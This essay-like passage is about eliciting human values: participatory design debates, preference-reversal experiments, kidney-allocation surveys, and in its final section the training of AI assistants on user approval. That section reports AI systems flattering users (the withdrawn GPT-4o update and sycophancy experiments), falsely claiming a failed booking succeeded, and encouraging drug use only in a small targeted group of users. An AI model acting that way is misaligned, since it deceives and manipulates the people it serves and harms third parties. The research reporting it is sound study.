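An opponent objects that participation costs too much. He argues that companies that practised it would make less profit and run short of capital, and that some would go bankrupt and their employees would lose their jobs. This objection appeals to the first principle because it claims that participation cannot work in a market economy. If he is right, participation would harm the people it is meant to help.

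Defenders of participation have two possible replies. One is to look for companies or countries that practise a lot of it and have not gone broke. If they find some, the objection in its original form fails under the third principle, new experience.

If they find none, they can use the second principle and argue that imposing systems on people conflicts with democratic ideals that rank above profit. Parliament could then require every company to let employees participate, so that no company would lose business to a competitor that refused. Klein and Hirschheim say that Norway did this, as did Germany to some extent. If the opponent denies that democracy ranks above profit, the parties debate that separately.

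The first reply is more convincing because it could persuade somebody who cares only about profit. The second is weaker than it looks, even for people who put democracy first. A national law puts domestic companies on an equal footing with each other but not with foreign competitors, so the opponent could raise the same objection about exports.

The example still shows that evidence can help answer some questions in a dispute about values. An opponent who learns of a profitable participatory company has to change his argument or give it up. However, the principles are more useful for eliminating values than for choosing among those that remain. Putting invoices first and putting drug records first are both possible, and both fit what is known about hospitals. Each principle is also itself a rule about which values people ought to accept, so the principles do not get from "is" to "ought" without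 help, although Klein and Hirschheim sometimes suggest that they do.

### People who are not in the debate

Rational discourse requires that everyone can take part, but most of the people a system affects will never attend a meeting about it. Ulrich's critical systems heuristics addresses this problem more directly. His twelve questions cover four issues, listed by i2Insights as the bases of motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. The table applies the questions to the housing office, with a manager's possible answers to the "is" form and an applicant's to the "ought" form.

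| Question | What is the case (a manager) | What ought to be (an applicant) |
|---|---|---|
| **Motivation** | | |
| 1. Who benefits? | The lettings department | People who need homes |
| 2. What is the purpose? | To fill flats quickly | To house people in the worst conditions first |
| 3. What measures success? | Days that flats stand empty | Months that families spend in unfit housing |
| **Power** | | |
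| 4. Who decides? | The head of lettings | A panel that includes tenants |
| 5. What does the decision maker control? | The ranking rule and the appeals process | The ranking rule |
| 6. What is outside the decision maker's control? | The law and the number of flats | The appeals process as well |
| **Knowledge** | | |
| 7. Who provides expertise? | Letting officers and the software supplier | Doctors and hostel staff as well |
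| 8. What knowledge is relevant? | Rent records and letting times | What it is like to wait |
| 9. What assures people that it will work? | The supplier's tests | An independent check on who gets flats |
| **Legitimacy** | | |
| 10. Who speaks for people it harms who are not involved? | Nobody | An independent adviser |
| 11. How can those people challenge its outlook? | With a complaints form | At a hearing that can change the rule |
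| 12. Where can people reconcile different views of it? | Nowhere | At a yearly public review |

The first nine questions concern the people involved in a system, and the last three concern people who are affected by it but not involved. According to *Critical Systems Heuristics*, people often talk past each other because they have drawn the boundaries of the problem differently without noticing. The manager and the applicant might argue about whether the program works well because the manager is counting empty days and the applicant is counting months in a hostel.

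The questions also give outsiders a way to challenge experts. An applicant who knows nothing about software can ask why the office measures empty days. The supplier's engineers know how to count them, but their expertise doesn't show that this is the right thing to count. By asking, the applicant puts the burden of proof on the engineers without having to prove her own measure is better.

Ulrich therefore depended less on an ideal debate than Habermas did. He hoped for what he called a critical solution, in which people at least know which value judgements a plan rests on, even if nobody can show that those judgements are right. But he still needed debate to justify the answers in the right-hand column. If an applicant proposes that tenants should sit on the panel, for example, the managers and other applicants may have good reasons to reject the proposal.

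### Ivanov's doubts

In 1993, Ivanov complained that his colleagues had reduced ethics to exposing and perhaps negotiating conflicts of interest, and added that this barely touched even on democracy. His earlier paper, *Some summary reflections, doubts, and hopes through critical thinking critically considered* (1991), describes how this reduction happens. It is mainly about soft systems methodology, in which members of an organisation compare models of their activities with what actually happens and debate what to change. In Ivanov's account, ethics is first reduced to communicating well, which is then reduced to negotiating and renegotiating how people see their situation.

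The method's leading text treats continuous learning as its unquestioned prime value, but Ivanov found no explanation in it of what makes learning good. The complaint is fair, because the billing department could learn from each round of talks how to get more hours out of the ward, and that learning would not necessarily be good.

He also pointed to a difficulty raised by critics who study power and ideology. If people cannot distinguish someone's true interests from the preferences she expresses, whoever has more power ends up deciding what her interests are. For example, the ward may ask for only 30 hours because it has learned that it never gets more. A mediator who takes this request as the ward's interest will record an agreement and overlook the reason for it.

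Ivanov had several doubts about ideal debate as well:

- It presupposes what it should produce, namely people who are able and willing to argue rationally and to rely on nothing but the better argument. Ivanov took this point from Ulrich, who had noticed the paradox himself.
- The people who organise a debate can refuse the burden of proof. They may simply say that it would cost too much to answer the question, or to get the consent of everyone affected.
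- Anyone can ask "Why not?" in a few seconds, but a good answer may take weeks. People could use easy questions to undermine practices that embody a lot of accumulated experience.
- Consultants say they want as many people as possible to take part, but they tend to mean harmless partners and supporters. They leave out the "deadly opponents".
- Universities have tried harder than most institutions to run on reason, and yet the supporters of ideal debate have not achieved it even there.

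The paradox is less damaging than it sounds, because people can get better at arguing by doing it, even if they start badly. The third doubt is a reason to limit repeated questions, as courts do, but people should usually be able to give some answer when asked about a practice that rests on real experience.

Refusing to answer and leaving out opponents are more serious problems, because organisers who do either can still claim that everyone agreed. A consultant who interviews cooperative midwives and skips the one who thinks the whole billing system should be abolished can easily report a consensus. Asking Ulrich's tenth question would reveal the omission, but the organisers also decide which questions to ask.

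In *Presuppositions in Information Systems Design*, Ivanov later commented on a related paper that Hirschheim and Klein wrote with Kalle Lyytinen. He asked why everyone should strive for an ideal speech situation, and called its conditions "counterfactual and patently absurd". He thought the appeal to it was wishful thinking unless one already accepted something like Kant's ethics. He was right that the rules of debate are already a moral position. For example, a person who thinks that a midwife and a director should have an equal say has accepted a good deal of ethics before the debate starts.

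### Votes and accepted values

Two steps in Klein and Hirschheim's route from goals to ethics lead back to preferences people already have, even though such a route is supposed to improve on the preferences it starts from.

The first is voting, which they use when equally strong arguments support more than one design ideal. Suppose the hospital's debate ends like this, and 18 billing clerks and 11 midwives vote. If everyone votes for their own department, billing wins by 18 to 11, and the result reflects how many people each department employs. One vote per department would produce a tie, and the ward might win if patients could vote. The hospital therefore has to make another value judgement about who votes before it can settle the first one by voting.

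Klein and Hirschheim could reply that people who have been through a debate vote, as jurors do, for the better argument rather than for what they want. Some clerks might vote for the ward after hearing about wrong doses. But a ballot doesn't show whether a clerk weighed the arguments or only wanted the hours. The participants also have to judge whether the arguments are equally strong, and a majority that is losing the debate has a reason to say they are.

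The other step is the appeal to values that society already accepts. The second reply in the argument about participation relies on such an appeal, because it requires people to agree that democracy ranks above profit. Klein and Hirschheim describe this ideal as Jeffersonian. They also use slavery as an example of a higher standard correcting a lower one, because nobody would now change the constitution to allow it. But Thomas Jefferson owned slaves, and the United States Constitution permitted slavery until 1865, so anyone who applied the same check in 1850 would have found that the constitution supported the slaveholders.

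Their approach has two ways to deal with this. The fourth bridge principle lets people criticise accepted values in the light of new moral ideas, and they count a norm as legitimate only if it has itself been through a rational discourse. But somebody still has to judge whether a new moral idea is an improvement, and if the participants disagree, they need another debate, which may end in another vote.

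So people fall back on their preferences to decide whatever the arguments leave unsettled, but those preferences may be better by then. People have had to defend them in front of others, and some will have dropped claims they could not defend. A hospital that followed this procedure would have a better basis for its choice than one that asked each department to fill in a form, though it would not have shown that the choice was right.

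Klein and Hirschheim agree that nobody can fully meet Habermas's conditions, but argue that a workable approximation is enough if it removes the worst inequalities and makes debate reasonably fair, as in a parliament that functions well. They also argue that people should not give up on moral argument just because it may never converge on one system of values. Physicists use their theories without knowing whether they are converging on the ultimate truth about matter and energy. Mathematicians continue their work even though Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some questions undecided.

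These comparisons are a reply to anyone who demands certainty, but they are weaker evidence that moral debate makes progress. Physicists can compare a theory's predictions with measurements that do not depend on what they want to be true. Albert's principle about new experiences allows a similar check when a value has bad results, but people first have to agree that the results are bad.

Approximation is also risky, because meeting only some of the conditions can leave people worse off. If the hospital encourages a junior midwife to say frankly what she thinks of the director's plan, it comes closer to Habermas's third condition. But if the director can still refuse her a promotion, the hospital is no closer to the fourth, and she would have been safer keeping quiet. An organisation should probably limit what managers can do to people who speak up before it asks them to be candid.

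Others have tried to make the ideal more usable. Visala combines Habermas's idea with Rawls's initial situation, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will have. A hospital employee who did not know whether she would work in billing or on the ward would have no reason to favour billing's guarantee. Visala also examines how far organisations could approach such a principle given their political games. Ross and Chiasson (2011) argue that information systems researchers can learn from Habermas's later work, which clarified the ideal speech situation, the ideal of consensus and the idea that everyone should take part. They sketch how designers could use this work to determine a system's requirements.

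Klein and Hirschheim's other reply comes from the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who argued that anyone who sincerely enters an argument has already agreed to listen to objections, give reasons and not use force. A critic who argues that rational discourse is impossible therefore relies on the rules he rejects. Apel also held that people who argue must consider the claims that absent people could make, which would oblige the midwives and clerks to think about patients.

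This is a good answer to a critic like Ivanov, who gives reasons and presumably expects others to weigh them. It shows less about what people owe each other when they are not arguing. Billing's manager can discuss the hospital's budget honestly and still decline to discuss her 40 hours. She does not contradict herself, because she has not entered an argument about them. The director would have to use power to draw her into one, by making the guarantee depend on her giving reasons for it.

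## Whether asking people reveals their preferences or shapes them

A billing clerk who has to defend her department's share of the programmers' time may want something different by the end of the debate. People may also change what they want while filling in a form, even when nobody argues with them. Designers who treat stated preferences as final usually assume that the preference existed before the question and that any fair question would reveal it. Psychologists began using bets to test this assumption around 1970.

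### Two ways to ask about a bet

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave students pairs of bets such as this one:

- The safer bet offers a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1.
- The long shot offers a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2.

A bet with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 is worth $3.95 on average, almost the same as the $3.94 for a bet with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

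Someone who prefers the safer of two bets should presumably ask a higher price for it. Across six pairs of bets, the 173 students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83 per cent of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) did so every time they chose the safer bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and put a higher price on the safer bet, and 144 never did.

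Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by how people work out each answer. Someone pricing the long shot needs an answer in dollars, so she starts from the $16 prize and reduces it to allow for the risk, usually by too little. Students priced the long shots $3.56 above their expected value. They priced the safer bets 7 cents below theirs, because someone who starts from $4 with a 99 per cent chance of winning has little to adjust. People choosing between two bets have no such starting figure. They can compare the chances and losses directly, and the difference between 99 and 33 per cent is obvious. A second experiment with 49 pairs supports this explanation. Increasing the long shot's prize relative to the safer bet's affected only the students' prices, while the size of the possible losses affected only their choices.

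Carelessness alone can't explain the pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student has one true preference and sometimes reports it wrongly. To fit the first experiment, the share of true preferences for the safer bet times the share for the long shot would have to be 0.295, which is impossible because two shares that add up to 1 have a product of at most 0.25.

In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money after long instructions and several chances to reconsider. Six of them reversed every time they could and five did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safer of two bets three times out of three. He had priced that bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Someone could have sold him the long shot for 550 points, let him swap it for the safer bet he preferred,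 and bought that back for 400. He would have ended up with neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the same trades could have been repeated.

The experimenter explained this kind of trap to students who resisted changing their answers. Of the eleven she interviewed, six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the trap, and two insisted that their original answers expressed their true feelings. Experience with gambling doesn't seem to eliminate these reversals either. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found them among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

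Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if equally valid procedures rank the same options differently. Many theories of rational choice assume that such procedures give the same ranking. If rankings of flats vary with the procedure as rankings of bets do, the letting site could get one ranking by asking the nurse which of two flats she would rather have, and another by asking the highest rent she would pay for each. The question about rent might draw her attention to whatever she can easily express in pounds, such as bus fares, and away from noise. A site meant to serve what the user says she wants would then have two conflicting instructions.

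### Fischhoff's range and the constructive approach

In a 1991 article, *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of views about how settled people's values are before they are asked. At one end is the view that people have settled values on almost any subject, so an interviewer only has to ask clearly. At the other end is the view that they have settled values on a few basic matters and must work out the rest when asked. In between is the view that people have stable values of moderate complexity, which help them start on a new question but don't answer it.

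Which view is right may depend on the topic. People are more likely to have a settled answer if the subject is familiar, matters to them personally and involves few consequences, especially if they have experienced those consequences. The nurse knows how she feels about sleeping above a bar once somebody mentions it. But a housing applicant asked how many months of waiting should count as much as one child's asthma has probably never thought about it, and she may have no number in mind even if she cares a great deal about both.

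A designer who assumes that the applicant has a settled answer may build a ranking on a figure that his own wording produced. But if he assumes she has none, he may lecture her about something she has understood for years.

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, examined a case in which people's preferences are largely unsettled. Economists had been using surveys to ask people what they would pay to protect wetlands, groundwater or forest wildlife, a method called contingent valuation, and the American government was drafting rules for assessing damage to such resources. Critics objected that the answers expressed intentions rather than behaviour and that the questionnaires omitted important information. Gregory and colleagues thought that most people had no existing dollar value for a wetland to report. They compared a good interviewer to an architect helping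 to build a value, rather than an archaeologist uncovering one.

Their constructive approach breaks the question into parts. People first set out what matters about the wetland, such as birds, fishing and flood protection. They then judge how good or bad different results would be for each of these, and how much each matters relative to the others. The analyst combines these judgements, much as in a weighted sum, and checks how much the total changes if some of the judgements change. Fischhoff (2005) complains that psychologists who joined contingent valuation studies rarely had the chance to present a full design philosophy of this sort, and that many economists knew these psychologists only from the quarrels over the method.

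The approach makes the interviewer's influence easier to see but does not remove it, because the way the interviewer structures the questions still shapes the answers. For example, people may give wildlife more total weight when it is split into birds, fish and otters than when it is listed as one item. Careful interviewers can try several ways of dividing the question and show people where their answers conflict. Even then, some people may be unable to make their values consistent.

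### Turning public comparisons into weights

Kidney allocation has become a common test case for eliciting moral views. A kidney exchange arranges donor swaps among patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor. Often several sets of swaps would help the same number of patients, so someone has to decide which patients get priority. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to derive this priority from the views of members of the public.

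The researchers first asked 100 people to name characteristics that an allocation policy morally ought to consider, and characteristics it ought not to. They kept the three most popular categories and gave each two possible values: age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). Combining these values gave eight possible patients. Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs of these patients, making 8,092 comparisons in total.

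The researchers converted the comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which treats each pair as a contest. If patients i and j have scores pᵢ and pⱼ, the chance that a randomly chosen participant picks i is

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other illness scored 1.00. The same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236, so under the model the healthier one would win 81 per cent of their contests (1.00 / 1.236). The 70-year-old who drank heavily and had a history of skin cancer scored 0.003.

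These scores measure how widely people agree, though they are easily misread as measures of importance. If nine people in ten thought that one patient should come slightly ahead of another, the first patient's score would be nine times the second's, even though the difference they saw was small. Freedman and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the scores only to break ties, after the program has found the largest possible number of transplants. In simulations of five years of matching, the ordinary program matched about 62 per cent of each type of patient, while the program with scores matched the top type nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Because only the order of the scores mattered, replacing them with evenly spaced ones from 1 to 0.993 made almost no difference.

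How the researchers asked probably influenced which characteristics received any weight. Eighty of the 100 people said that the policy should consider age, but the survey had given age as an example. Only 18 mentioned whether a patient had dependents, so that characteristic never reached the second stage. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about the same kind of decision and asked directly about characteristics that people had not raised. Twelve considered dependents relevant. The samples differ and the second is small, but a program built on the first survey would have left out a characteristic that many people apparently care about once they think of it.

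Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and advise against using the weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and others to take part, and would give the people making the comparisons expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### Asking the same question again

Freedman and colleagues asked each participant about each pair once, as most studies of this kind do. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the questions. Participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the order of patients and characteristics shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, and analysed responses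 from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

Instability here means the share of a participant's answers that differed from their usual answer to the same pair of patients. Someone who picks one patient in eight sessions and the other in two has an instability of 20 per cent. The measure can't exceed 50 per cent, so 14 per cent represents more instability than it would on a scale that ran to 100.

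In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with up to five sessions. Of the 1,410 participants, they analysed 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

| Study | People analysed | Sessions | Average share of changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues, first study | 19 | Up to 10 | About 10% on the one pair that clearly divided people |
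| Boerstler and colleagues, second study | 52 | Up to 10 | 12–14% on pairs that divided people, 1% or less on clear ones |
| Keswani and colleagues | 404 | 3 to 5 | 6–20%, depending on the pair |

The abstract of the 2024 paper gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent for controversial pairs, somewhat higher than its pair-by-pair results. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study answered each of the six repeated pairs the same way every time.

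Rushing does not seem to explain why people changed their answers. On the pairs that divided people, participants in the second study took longer when they went against their usual choice, for example an average of 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1. They changed their answers most when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority. Some may have been indifferent and picked either one. That would be a consistent attitude, but the choice would still matter to the patients.

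Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each session and checked how often two models would pick the same patient. In the second study, models from the same person's sessions agreed 80 per cent of the time, and models of different people agreed 73 per cent of the time. Models of an invented decision maker who followed one rule perfectly agreed only 89 per cent of the time, because a model based on 60 answers captures a rule only roughly. Some of the disagreement between a person's own sessions therefore comes from the method, and the small gap between 80 and 73 per cent does not by itself show that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers.

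Close calls create a practical difficulty for anyone who builds a decision-support system this way. The designer learns most about where a person draws the line from these cases, so a program that picks the most informative questions will tend to ask about them. But people's answers also vary most in these cases. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) gives a related warning that the value of choosing questions adaptively depends on how variable people's answers are.

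A shift in someone's stated weights matters more when the decision is close to its tipping point. In the housing office, rule A beats rule B if the weight on speed is above 0.5. A manager whose weight varies between 0.6 and 0.8 always gets rule A, but an official whose weight varies between 0.45 and 0.55 gets rule A on some days and rule B on others. For the official, the program should report a near tie instead of a winner.

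### Why people change their answers

In interviews by Keswani and colleagues, four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about whether a characteristic mattered while they were explaining it. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant should not count, then began to use them as a sign of how well the patient would be able to live. Six participants were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information might change their decision. The researchers describe this as people constructing their preferences as they go, and suggest that such discussions may be desirable if they bring people closer to their final views.

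The larger study relied mainly on choices. Participants who finished all five sessions also described how they had made their decisions, but the researchers had no record of why anyone's answers had changed. They grouped the 404 people by how steady their answers and the models of their decisions were. The 147 who were steady on both measures relied on fewer characteristics over time, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them or perhaps because they were tired. Another 153 were unsteady on both measures and kept changing the importance they gave to each characteristic. Personal models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher when predicting this group's choices.

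A designer should follow the first group's later answers if its members had thought things through, and probably their earlier ones if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can seldom tell which happened from choices alone, even over several sessions, and need to ask people for their reasons. Their participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients over a couple of weeks, so the figures may not hold for doctors or for longer periods.

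### When a language model asks the questions

Interviews reveal people's reasons better than forms do, but they are expensive. Language models could make them cheap. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, a 2025 paper on finding out what clients need, cites earlier work in which a chatbot made people less likely to give minimal answers to a web survey. It also notes that people generally expect chatbots to communicate less well than humans do.

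*AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) compares interviews run by an AI system with a standardised survey. A large majority of respondents said that the conversation captured their individual views much better. Many would still have preferred the standard survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Respondents who had chosen to answer by voice strongly preferred the AI interview, but they may have liked the idea of speaking to a machine from the start.

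The timing of a question matters too. *When and How to Ask* (2026) reports a user study in which people chose the reply they would like from a recommendation system at different points in prepared conversations. They mostly preferred questions about general attributes while their needs were vague, and increasingly preferred to react to particular items as their needs became definite. This fits Fischhoff's idea that the right way to ask depends on how settled the answer is. But the study measured which questions people like, and a question they like can still shape their preferences.

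Open questions also have limits. A survey asked 1,500 people in 75 countries how they would instruct a language model to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats their short written answers as "top of mind" preferences, probably influenced by news stories and familiarity with AI. An interviewer could ask follow-up questions, but each one is another chance to influence the answer. Asking the nurse "You sleep by day, so would noise bother you?" reminds her of something she cares about, while asking "Would you really want to live above a bar?" shows her which answer the interviewer expects.

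Respondents felt that an interview captured their views, but they might have felt equally well understood if the interviewer had led them to new ones. Their feeling is therefore weak evidence that they already held those views. Researchers could learn more by giving several AI interviewers different opening questions and checking whether similar people end up with similar answers.

### Noise or construction

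These results count against treating a person's first answer as final, but they do not show that people have no values. Lichtenstein and Slovic paired bets of nearly equal worth so that a small effect could reverse people's ranking of them. Hardly anyone would reverse between a bet worth $4 and one worth $400. In both studies by Boerstler and colleagues, people gave their usual answer at least 99 per cent of the time on the pairs where nearly everyone favoured the same patient. Participants in the larger study by Keswani and colleagues were less consistent, but they still changed only about 6 per cent of their answers on the pair they answered most consistently.

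The results also do not show that experts know better. None of these studies compared participants with experts who had the right answers, and surgeons may waver over close decisions too. An official who learns that applicants change one answer in seven has a reason to ask them again, but not to substitute his own answers. Consistent answers do not prove what someone wants either, since a person who has given up on getting a dry room may ask for the same damp one ten times.

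Defenders of stated preferences can reply that every measurement contains error, and that careful, repeated questions reduce it. Repetition does reduce random error, but not an error that always goes the same way. If someone has a settled view but gives the wrong answer 14 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, the majority of three answers will be wrong about 5 per cent of the time and the majority of five about 2 per cent. But the student who priced the safer bet at 400 points gave the same figure three times, so repeating the question only confirmed the reversal.

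Careful elicitation therefore requires varying the method, showing people where their answers conflict and letting them decide what to do about it. Nine of the eleven students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed changed at least one answer when they saw the conflict. That supports the defenders, although the experimenter was trying to persuade the students and grew more insistent with those who held out.

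An experiment could test whether people's inconsistent answers are noise around settled preferences or whether the method of asking helps create those preferences. Researchers would randomly assign people to begin either by choosing between options or by pricing them. Everyone would then see the conflicts in their answers, think them over without pressure and settle on a ranking. Some weeks later, both groups would answer both kinds of question. If the inconsistencies had been noise, the two groups should give much the same rankings. If each group kept to a different ranking for both kinds of question, the first method would have helped create the preference.

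If two groups of housing applicants answered the same questions in different orders and ended up with the same ranking, that would show that the order had not determined the result, and a housing office could rely on their answers with more confidence. The preferences might still be new, because both groups could have reasoned their way to the same view while answering. If the rankings still differed, the person who wrote the questionnaire would have decided part of the ranking by choosing which question came first, and would need a reason for that choice other than the applicants' answers.

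## What happens when AI systems are trained on user approval

Developers train an AI assistant on user approval by collecting people's reactions to its replies, adjusting it to produce more of what people liked, and releasing it again. The next reactions then depend partly on what the assistant has been telling people. Each round should make the assistant more useful if approval is a good guide to people's interests, but if people sometimes approve of replies that are bad for them, training will produce more of those too.

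### From comparisons to a trained system

Preference learning usually starts with comparisons. A person reads two replies to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a program that gives any reply a number, r. They adjust the numbers until the chance that someone prefers reply a to reply b is as close as possible to

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

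This is the Bradley–Terry model that Freedman and colleagues used for kidney patients, with r as the logarithm of a patient's score. The predicted split depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A gap of 0 means people split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73 per cent prefer a, and a gap of 3 means 95 per cent do.

Developers then train the assistant towards replies with a higher reward. They also subtract a penalty that grows as its behaviour moves away from where it started, because otherwise it might drift into odd text that the reward model happens to score highly. If β is the strength of this hold, the assistant that does best under the combined score has

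new odds of a over b = old odds × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. Before training, the assistant praises the plan half the time and points out the flaw the other half. If 73 per cent of people prefer the praise, the reward gap is about 1. With β at 0.5, training raises the odds of praise to exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the assistant praises the flawed plan about 88 per cent of the time.

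| Strength of the hold (β) | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 98% |

When β is 1, the assistant flatters as often as people preferred flattery. When β is below 1, training exaggerates the majority's preference. At 0.5, the assistant would mention the flaw only 12 per cent of the time, although 27 per cent of people preferred to hear about it.

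Like the kidney patients' scores, the reward gap measures how widely people agree, not how much is at stake for them.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Its behaviour was an extreme case of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

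OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong with an update to ChatGPT. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether replies are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

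An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores the frank reply one point above the flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores it one point below. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20, the frank reply leads by 0.6 points. With β at 0.5, an assistant that initially flattered half the time ends up flattering 23 per cent of the time. If the weights are instead 40 and 60 per cent, the flattering reply leads by 0.2 points and the assistant ends up flattering 60 per cent of the time.

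The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company went with the users' approval over the testers' impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial could not correct the training because people who enjoy flattery will reward it in both.

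OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It gives no figures and does not compare the model with a version trained without thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from training on user approval.

### How people rate advice that takes their side

Experiments can show more directly whether people approve of advice that serves them or others badly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 participants. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 participants.

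In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Some participants read an AI reply that took their side, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the live experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI system for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the system to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

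| Effect of a reply that took the participant's side | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, adviser described as human or AI (801) | Real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the replies that took their side about 9 to 15 per cent higher. They also trusted the adviser more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained a system on these ratings would teach it to make people less willing to apologise. In the experiment that varied the description of the adviser, participants gave lower ratings to advice they thought came from an AI system, but it influenced them just as much.

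Much of the harm falls on people who never see the conversation, such as a friend who doesn't get an apology. A thumbs-up from the user contains no information about that friend's interests, even if the user thinks carefully before clicking.

The experiments compared an adviser that took the participant's side with one that condemned the participant, and included no neutral adviser. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people's dislike of being told off. The real conflicts were also ambiguous, so some people who left the chat more convinced that they were right may have been right. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after the chat, not what they went on to do.

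In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini under four sets of instructions. The first told the model to put accuracy ahead of agreement, the second to be gently supportive, and the third to agree with the user almost regardless of the facts. The fourth, included for comparison, gave only the task. A simulated user pressed each version to accept wrong answers to factual questions. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the task-only version 59.6 per cent and the most agreeable version 8.7 per cent.

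In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day week, with one of four versions of an AI system. In another, 198 people each used one of these versions for feedback on emails they had written. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the ordinary one.

Participants did not rate the agreeable versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which suggests that extra flattery may gain a developer little. However, each study had about 50 people per version, so the researchers could have missed a small effect. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly either. Flattery may do little harm when someone is writing a complaint about headphones, but much more when a friendship is at stake. The accuracy scores came from separate tests, so participants may have disliked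 the accurate version's manner rather than its accuracy.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then picked one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic system, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other systems to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

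### Training that singles out a few users

An assistant often knows something about the person it is talking to, so it can treat users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when such an assistant is trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with a small, already safety-trained model from Meta and used other language models to play its users. After each round of simulated conversations, they trained the model on the ratings and repeated the process.

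In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Simulated users, who couldn't see the error, tended to mark the assistant down for admitting it. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

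The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2 per cent and behaved properly with everyone else. To see why, suppose each user gives 1 point for the kind of reply they prefer and takes away 1 for the other kind. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 points. Telling the two groups apart and giving each the replies it prefers earns 1. The difference is only 0.04 points, but training that maximises approval still favours the higher score.

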